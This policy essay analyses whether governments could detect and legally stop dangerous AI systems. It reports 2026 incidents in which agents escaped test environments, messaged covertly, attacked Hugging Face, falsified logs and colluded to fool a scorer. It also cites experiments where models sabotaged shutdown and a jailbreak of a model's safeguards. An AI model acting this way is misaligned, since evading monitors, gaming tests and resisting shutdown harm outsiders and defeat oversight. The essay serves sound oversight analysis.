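Critics can argue that Perez's measures would work against ordinary faults but fail against a system that anticipates them. Safety law has often dealt with people who cheat, such as the Volkswagen managers and engineers whose cars were programmed to pass emissions tests, but neither those cars nor an escalator can plan to evade a safety measure. A capable enough AI system might wait until a payment delay had passed, corrupt the backup records before acting, or persuade an official to restart it.

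One of Perez's own examples supports this objection. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers that would shut the plant down safely in an emergency. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. People wrote that software, but an AI system skilled at hacking might attack the same controls.

The incident study does little to answer the objection, because Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither looks much like a system with a plan to escape. Laboratory evidence is more worrying. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown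 mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, so the results show that models can resist but don't indicate how often they would in ordinary use.

Perez replies that a stop should never depend on the agent's cooperation, so people should control its passwords and permissions from somewhere it cannot reach. Ordinary security does seem to matter. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), OpenAI's escaped agents used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. Protecting those logins better would have closed that route, whatever the agents were trying to do.

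The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* accepts that a superintelligence could probably stop people from pressing an off-button, but argues that the button would still be valuable against less capable systems. This is a strong reply because people will have to deal with many such systems, and some could do great damage. Better controls could also change what a system chooses to do. In the off-switch example, controls that cut the robot's chance of bypassing people from 70% to 40% would make it return to asking permission.

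The robot would still have its own goal, and its chances would rise again if it became more capable while the controls stayed the same. Officials would have to keep improving the controls at least as quickly as developers improved the systems. Perez accepts that if engineers cannot make an agent reliably accept a stop, law cannot create that ability by declaring it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would also defeat any outside control, Bourgon's off-switch would be more useful, because governments could use it before anyone built such a system.

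## Whether officials would know in time

Officials can object only to what they know about. AI agents do much of their work on computers that a company controls, so officials depend on the developer, a victim, an outside tester or a willing employee to tell them what happened. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly officials find out.

### How long word took to arrive

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaping their test environments and attacking other companies over the internet. The table also includes a case involving OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal and one involving Google's Gemini. A dash marks an unclear date.

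| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face, which did not know the source | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (the source) |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | — |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | — | — | 30 July |
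| Google's Gemini case | May | — | — | September, when Google confirmed it |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the incident at least ten days, and perhaps as many as forty, before the Australian government, which learned of it at least ten weeks after it happened. Anthropic's disclosure, which according to Anadolu Agency covered breaches of three organisations, came at least three months after the first breach. Google's confirmation also came at least three months after the event. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack much sooner, but it did not work out that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

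### The attack on Hugging Face

On 26 August OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Three outside researchers published their own account the same day. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

In May, OpenAI was training agents in an environment that restricted their internet access. Some could not complete their tasks because they could not get the files they needed. On 12 May, one agent left a note in a shared store of software packages asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and they ended up using the store as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around then.

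In late June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, gained administrator access to the shared store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI discovered how much control the agents had gained only after the store crashed on 4 July. It took the store offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

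On 8 July, the agents found another way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the new board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

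The agents still tried to get a passing score. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it. One agent coordinated the work and assigned research to others. Some risked their own scores to gather information for the group. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, although many recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

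Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI gave much the same motive in its August report. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. An official who read only the early accounts would have known about the attack but perhaps misunderstood its purpose.

Hugging Face caught the intruders and disclosed the attack on 16 July. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It also knew by then that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but not whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day because, as a customer, it wanted to know whether the attack had exposed its data.

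OpenAI staff investigating another alarm, raised on 19 July, found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. This revealed that the two companies had been separately investigating the same incident.

OpenAI's staff had first noticed the agents' unauthorised messages about eight weeks earlier, but the company didn't understand their significance. Even an honest report to the government in June might therefore have described a minor technical problem.

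### Accidents and attempts to take power

None of these incidents was an attempt to take power. They happened during tests or ordinary work, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. In experiments after the attack, it found that the monitoring it recommends to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during the test.

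If those results hold up, a commercial product could not misbehave unnoticed for as long as the delays in July suggest. But the results are OpenAI's own, some are preliminary, and its researchers already knew what they were looking for.

The case is more worrying in another respect, because OpenAI needed weeks to see what was going on even though these agents were fairly easy to investigate. The agents left tens of thousands of messages behind, and OpenAI found that they openly described their attempts at deception in their written reasoning, the notes a model produces as it works through a problem. It also found little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers, as opposed to the automated graders. A system trying to hide its behavior from people would probably have taken longer to catch.

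### Why a more capable system may leave less evidence

An AI system's written reasoning is one of the best sources of evidence about its aims, but it may become less useful. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, is harder to monitor. If investigators cannot rely on a system's written reasoning, they have to infer its aims from its actions, which may look innocent until it has achieved those aims.

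Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which makes a good test result less reassuring. Suppose 10 out of every 100 systems are misaligned, and a test catches 90% of the misaligned systems that do not recognise it as a test. If none of them recognise it, the test catches nine, and only one of the 91 systems that pass is misaligned. If eight of the ten recognise it and behave well, the test catches fewer than two on average, and about 8% of the systems that pass are misaligned. That is close to the original 10%, so an official would learn little from a pass.

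The ExploitGym agents researched ways to edit or fake the records of their own actions because they wrongly thought the scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, but a better-informed agent might have known which records mattered.

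Training can reinforce behavior that makes AI systems hard to monitor. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model most responsible for the attack, it found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for breaking into parts of its environment. Both behaviors became more common as training went on. OpenAI found this pattern only after the attack prompted it to look.

The amount of evidence is also a problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to do much of the reading. Regulators would presumably have to do the same. That is risky if the AI reading the evidence has the same faults as the AI under investigation, or a reason to protect it.

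### Whether there will be warning shots

A warning shot is a visible but limited failure that alerts people before a larger one. Carlsmith expects these to become rarer as systems improve, but some of the most capable systems produced several in 2026, and they changed what politicians were willing to do.

California is the clearest example. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. On 18 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, he ordered state agencies to recommend many of the same measures. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cited agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. The agencies' recommendations came in November and included giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown.

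The attacks were one cause of the rush of proposals from both parties. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026) also linked the proposals to warnings by AI company employees. One employee, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and said people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The attacks probably made such warnings easier to believe.

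This is good evidence that companies would not bury every failure and that politicians would not ignore the ones they heard about. It is weaker evidence against Carlsmith's prediction, which is about systems that understand which failures people will notice, because the agents of July 2026 were still making mistakes about that.

The Hugging Face attack became public because the victim had a security team that detected it and a policy of openness that led it to publish before anyone knew the culprit. OpenAI's agents had misbehaved on the company's own servers in May and June, with much less effect on outsiders, and the public found out about that only after the attack. Officials may therefore learn of failures that hurt outsiders but miss many that don't, including early signs of worse ones.

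Companies can also become overconfident after fixing the problems they find. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it has observed, but after enough patches, the methods that remain will tend to be the ones its monitors miss.

### Incident reporting

The simplest way to inform officials is to make companies tell them. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the danger is imminent, developers must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that does not comply.

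*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53. Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. That evidence should help legislators decide what further rules they need. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

CalMatters reports that California's experts now want to shorten the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, and the proposal sets a 24-hour limit for an imminent catastrophe. The effect of the change depends on which event starts the reporting period. The next table applies both deadlines to three moments when OpenAI might have had to report. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

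| What starts the clock | Report due in 15 days | Report due in 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff trace an alarm to agents in a test | 12 July, during the attack | 29 June, 12 days before the attack |
| 5 July: staff find that agents have taken over the shared store | 20 July, a week after the attack | 7 July, four days before the attack |
| 20 July: staff link the agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 22 July, a day after OpenAI told the public |

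A 48-hour limit would have warned officials only if OpenAI had been required to report the earlier events, and under the present law it probably wasn't. Jefferson Public Radio describes reportable incidents as those involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. Agents passing notes in a software store fall far short of that. Newsom therefore asked his agencies how to extend reporting to a range of loss-of-control incidents.

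But a broader definition would also bring the state many more reports, most of them about harmless faults. Someone would have to recognise the important ones, and OpenAI's own responders failed to do that in June with far more information. Ziosi and colleagues treat how to sort reports as one of the main choices California has to make. A useful rule might require early reports of a few specific events, such as agents gaining administrator access or communicating when they are supposed to be isolated, even if no one has been harmed.

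Reports also have to reach the right government. Australia would not have learned about the Medicare portal through California's law alone, and that law exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may tell officials about risks that their company won't disclose. SB 53 protects workers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The panel that advised Newsom favored extending the protection to contractors and former employees, which could help people who speak after they resign, as Coxon did.

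Many employees are willing to speak publicly. Perez notes that more than 1,200 people at frontier companies signed a statement in July calling for an international ability to control the pace of automated AI development. But signing a statement alongside so many colleagues is much safer than giving a regulator internal documents, and legal protection matters mostly for employees who share documents.

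A whistleblower can expose what a company is hiding, but she is less help when nobody in the company has understood the problem. The team that saw the messages in May would have had little to report unless it had guessed where they would lead.

### Testing by government institutes

Officials can also examine models directly. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined the arrangement. Government staff can look for dangerous abilities before a release and raise concerns while the company still has time to respond. In June OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

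These agreements are voluntary. Perez points out that an executive order signed the same month states that it does not authorise any requirement for developers to get government approval first.

Testing before release would also have missed the model that did most of the hacking in July, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An institute would have needed access to models in development and to the company's records of how they behaved. It would also have had to be careful with its own tests, since the agents escaped from the kind of test an institute might run.

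### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Audits are meant to give officials an independent check on what a company tells them. In September 2026, California passed two laws to create a profession of AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) explains that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. Illinois's SB 315 also provides for independent audits.

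The November proposals would make audits compulsory in California. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed auditors would turn them into test procedures and keep assessing each model during training and use. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that auditors would have to get enough access to the models to assess them and would give regulators their unredacted findings. The legislature has not yet adopted any of these proposals.

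An auditor who visits occasionally could still miss what happens between visits. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could watch models during training, when much of the relevant behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's case. They could also ask awkward questions at the time, such as why a test is still running after an alarm.

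The METR and Redwood investigation shows why longer access helps. OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. After they reported that their data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them more data and let them return twice, for a total of six days. For much of the investigation, they thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the one coordinating the others.

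Six days was also not enough time to explain how the model came to behave this way. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, so a shorter one might have to establish the basic facts first. Officials would probably have only the shorter inquiry's findings when deciding whether to stop a system.

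### Auditors who need the companies' goodwill

Outside evaluators who depend on an AI company's invitation have a reason not to upset the company. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR staff member Rif Saurous said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them.

Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period the team could investigate and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed them to publish only 30 direct excerpts from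 the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than 100.

None of this means the report is misleading. It contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and it states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. But OpenAI had already admitted publicly that its agents were responsible. An evaluator would face more pressure if the company denied there was a problem and nobody outside had noticed one.

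California's panel suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies, so that an auditor who wrote a critical report would not lose the next job. CalMatters adds that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor who was not independent or competent enough. This would remove much of the pressure Saurous described, but not all of it, because the people qualified to do this work often move between companies, regulators and research groups. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

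## Whether officials have the legal power to order a stop

Officials who know that an AI system is dangerous still need a law that lets them stop it. In December 2026 the United States had no federal statute written for that purpose, although its government had forced two leading models offline in June. The European Union had such a law, but it mainly covered products on the market, and some of the most alarming behaviour of 2026 came from a model that was not for sale.

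### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards so that the public could use it, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

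After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models on Friday 12 June, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. About seven hours after the letter arrived, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the models were offline.

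Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reasons. It later tested eight other models, some much less capable than Fable, and found that all could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though it says government researchers who examined its safeguards agreed that the safeguards were very strong. It also argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a new model.

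Some observers suspected a different motive. As Kahn recounts, President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company is challenging in court. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme concern for national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition. The government could have cleared up some of the uncertainty about its motive by publishing its reasons.

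### An export rule used as a stop order

The Commerce Department's main power over exports with both civilian and military uses comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the act as the most likely basis for the order. The act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often sent such letters to companies exporting chips to China, but never one this broad. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relied on a section of the act about emerging technologies.

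US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even if both people are in California, which is why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. It is less clear that using a hosted model counts as receiving the technology, because the customer gets answers and the model stays on the company's servers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review doubts that the department could avoid this problem by treating the answers as the export, because the letter restricted the models themselves and most of the answers did not exist yet. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible. Anthropic complied and the government lifted the controls 18 days later, so the question remained unresolved.

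The decision also needed little agreement within the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The June order worked within hours because Anthropic cooperated, but it is weak evidence that the government could legally stop a misaligned model. Officials were worried about people misusing Fable, and nobody claimed that either model was pursuing goals of its own. The order also restricted who could use the models but did not bar Anthropic from running them. If the company had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, and its American employees could have kept using both models. A misaligned agent with access to a power grid would be just as dangerous if its user were American.

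### The terms of return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic says its new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

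*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter setting conditions for the models' return. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed. An order about one jailbreak had therefore given officials some influence over models Anthropic had not yet built, under terms Congress had never debated.

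Some European lawmakers said Washington's ability to cut off access showed that Europe needed its own AI. Countries that depend on an AI system may see another country's power to stop it as a threat, and may respond by building systems that the other country can't stop.

### A request that OpenAI did not refuse

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, the government restricted another model without issuing an order. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

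OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but the company said in a statement reported by DW that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

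The restrictions ended in early July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI permission, saying the company had never needed any. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, so it had good reason to agree. An informal request can work as quickly as an order and leaves less for a court to review, but it works only if the company agrees.

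### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act contains duties and powers for stopping AI. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that their overseers can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26(5), a business using such a system must suspend its use and tell the authorities if it has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU is still phasing in its rules for high-risk systems.

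Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky system breaking the Act's rules can require the company to fix the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country while the European Commission and other member states consider whether the measure was justified. The procedure resembles Europe's handling of unsafe products such as faulty toasters and toys. It could work well for a hiring system that discriminates against women, but it may be too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out over three days.

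The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 93 lets it "request" that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer doesn't comply, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can argue its case before being fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026.

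A developer that withdrew its model from Europe could still run it in California, so a European order would probably do less than the June order to stop a model everywhere. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether the rule on real-world testing would bring an escaped agent under the Act, and a regulator might have to argue the point during an emergency.

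### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows the science minister to order a company to stop or correct a breach of certain duties, including safety duties for the most computationally demanding models. A company that ignores such an order can be fined at most 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is too little to deter a large developer, so compliance depends mostly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

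China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules were written largely to control what chatbots tell the public, but officials could presumably use the same powers against a system that was dangerous for other reasons. The rules don't cover technology that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they would exempt a model used only inside a laboratory, as European law might.

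### An executive order and two Californian proposals

Ten days before the Anthropic order, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. The White House official who spoke to Axios said the executive order bars any mandatory federal licensing of AI releases. Perez reads it more narrowly, as merely not authorising such a requirement. His reading fits better with the Commerce Department's later use of an older law to make Anthropic apply for a licence. Under either reading, a later president could revoke the executive order, and Congress could override it by statute.

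In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a way to shut down a model before they began training it, if the training cost more than $100 million. The requirement would have covered training and the copies under the developer's control, including a model still in testing. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security by concentrating on the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, the reporting law he signed the next year, does not require a way to shut models down.

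In *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, California's agencies recommended in November 2026 an emergency power that would let the state order a shutdown itself. This would go further than SB 1047, which would have made companies keep a shutdown capability and let the attorney general ask a court to enforce it. The new power could matter well beyond California because many leading developers have their headquarters there, but the legislature would have to create it first.

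Congress could also limit what California can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on overseeing advanced AI, would originally have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build better ones with little human involvement. The bill mainly concerns what officials know, but it could also determine whether states can give themselves more power to act.

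### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is the House bill that would most directly fill the gap in federal law. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Non-commercial use is exempt.

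The Department of Homeland Security could issue an order once it had determined that one of four kinds of incident had happened. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists them:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
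- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the third trigger requires any damage, so officials could act on a warning shot. They could not act on a prediction, however convincing, because the incident must already have occurred. The other triggers are also very broad. A system that leaves a minor mistake out of a log has arguably hidden an action from a monitor. The bill therefore requires a proportionate response, and its milder options include suspending particular accounts or switching customers to an earlier version. Switching versions could have helped the benefits minister whose ministry could not manage without its AI, if the earlier version did not have the same fault.

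A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That is far more than the $500 million a year the smallest covered company would earn. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in penalties. The bill therefore also allows the attorney general to ask a judge to order the company to comply.

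The company would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order. It also does not require the department to specify what the company must fix before a restart, which the FAA did for the 737 MAX.

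### The attack it might not have covered

The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything publicly about the attack. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and many people took it as a response. The earlier drafting date may explain why the bill fits the attack so badly. All four triggers exclude incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test.

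The department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on their test tasks when they broke in. Anadolu Agency concluded that the attack would not necessarily have triggered the bill's emergency powers.

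The model might not have been covered either. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), one of the two models involved had not been released, so no customer was paying for it. Even a commercial model might not be covered in its first year if "such technology" means that particular model, since it would have earned nothing the year before. The department could fix these problems because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year. The bill does not require it to update the definition of an incident, so Congress would probably have to narrow the testing exclusion itself.

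Some exclusion is reasonable because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and a company that risked a shutdown whenever a test found something would have an incentive to test less. But the exclusion could end once a system leaves the test environment, because if an agent reaches somebody else's computers, it makes little difference to the victim whether a test sent it there.

### Where Congress stood in December

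The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If it did not pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that several AI bills were circulating, some of which would require a kill switch, but that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to put into law.

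Such a bill had already stalled in the Senate. In September John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. His bill would have required companies to install a shutdown mechanism but left them to decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that the requirement might reach search engines and software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy thought would only cause delay.

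Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 House members. That is enough to set the agenda, but they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican House members. A veto is a real possibility. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, though she thinks he might have to reconsider on AI because restrictions have support in both parties.

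### The danger of giving officials this power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a government able to switch off an information technology could threaten free speech. He thinks officials would be far more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop a real emergency. Congress considered an emergency switch for the internet in 2010, and similar fears helped to defeat it.

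This objection is serious because a president's officials could turn off a chatbot that criticises the president. The AI Kill Switch Act would offer some protection by requiring the Homeland Security secretary to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, report each order to Congress and defend it before the appeals court. But all three officials work for the president, and the first appeal goes to the Homeland Security secretary, who issued the order. The court would be the first independent check, and the bill does not say how quickly the court must rule.

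Still, officials can already abuse their power over AI companies without the bill. The government stopped Fable and Mythos with an unpublished letter under a law that contains little about AI, and it restricted GPT-5.6 with a request. A statute that defined the grounds for an order and required a report to Congress could protect companies better than they were protected in June, but only if it replaced these improvised methods. The bill as written would leave the export power in place, so officials could use whichever power had fewer safeguards.

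Anthropic still supports a government power to block unsafe releases, though it had more reason than most to resent government intervention. It wants the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scale scores a jailbreak on how much new capability it provides, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker would need, and how easily someone could find it. A published scale would make it harder for officials to punish one company for a weakness they tolerate in another. However, companies would be helping to write the standard officials use to judge them, so the government would need experts who could challenge it.

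### Fast review can make fast orders easier to justify

Court review can let officials act on weaker evidence, even though it may seem to be an obstacle to stopping a dangerous system quickly. Suppose a shutdown costs users $50 million a day and lasts 18 days, the length of the order against Anthropic, for a total of $900 million. A shutdown that would prevent a $10 billion disaster is then worth ordering only if the chance of the disaster is above 9%.

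Now suppose that an independent body can examine the evidence and end a mistaken shutdown after three days. A false alarm then costs only $150 million, and the order is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above about 1.6%. Officials who know that their mistakes will be corrected quickly can therefore order shutdowns on weaker evidence, even though more of those orders will be mistaken.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers are usually right. A system that had hidden its aims from its developer might also look harmless after three days to a judge, who would then switch it back on. As a precaution, the system could return in stages, as Mythos did, starting with a small group of users.

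### Other objections

Thierer also expects a mandate to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop trying to do better. The worry is reasonable for detailed safety rules, which can tempt companies to satisfy an inspector. It applies less to a shutdown requirement, since it is hard to see how requiring an off-switch would lead a company to build a worse one. Newsom's worry that the public might relax once the law covered the biggest models seems more plausible.

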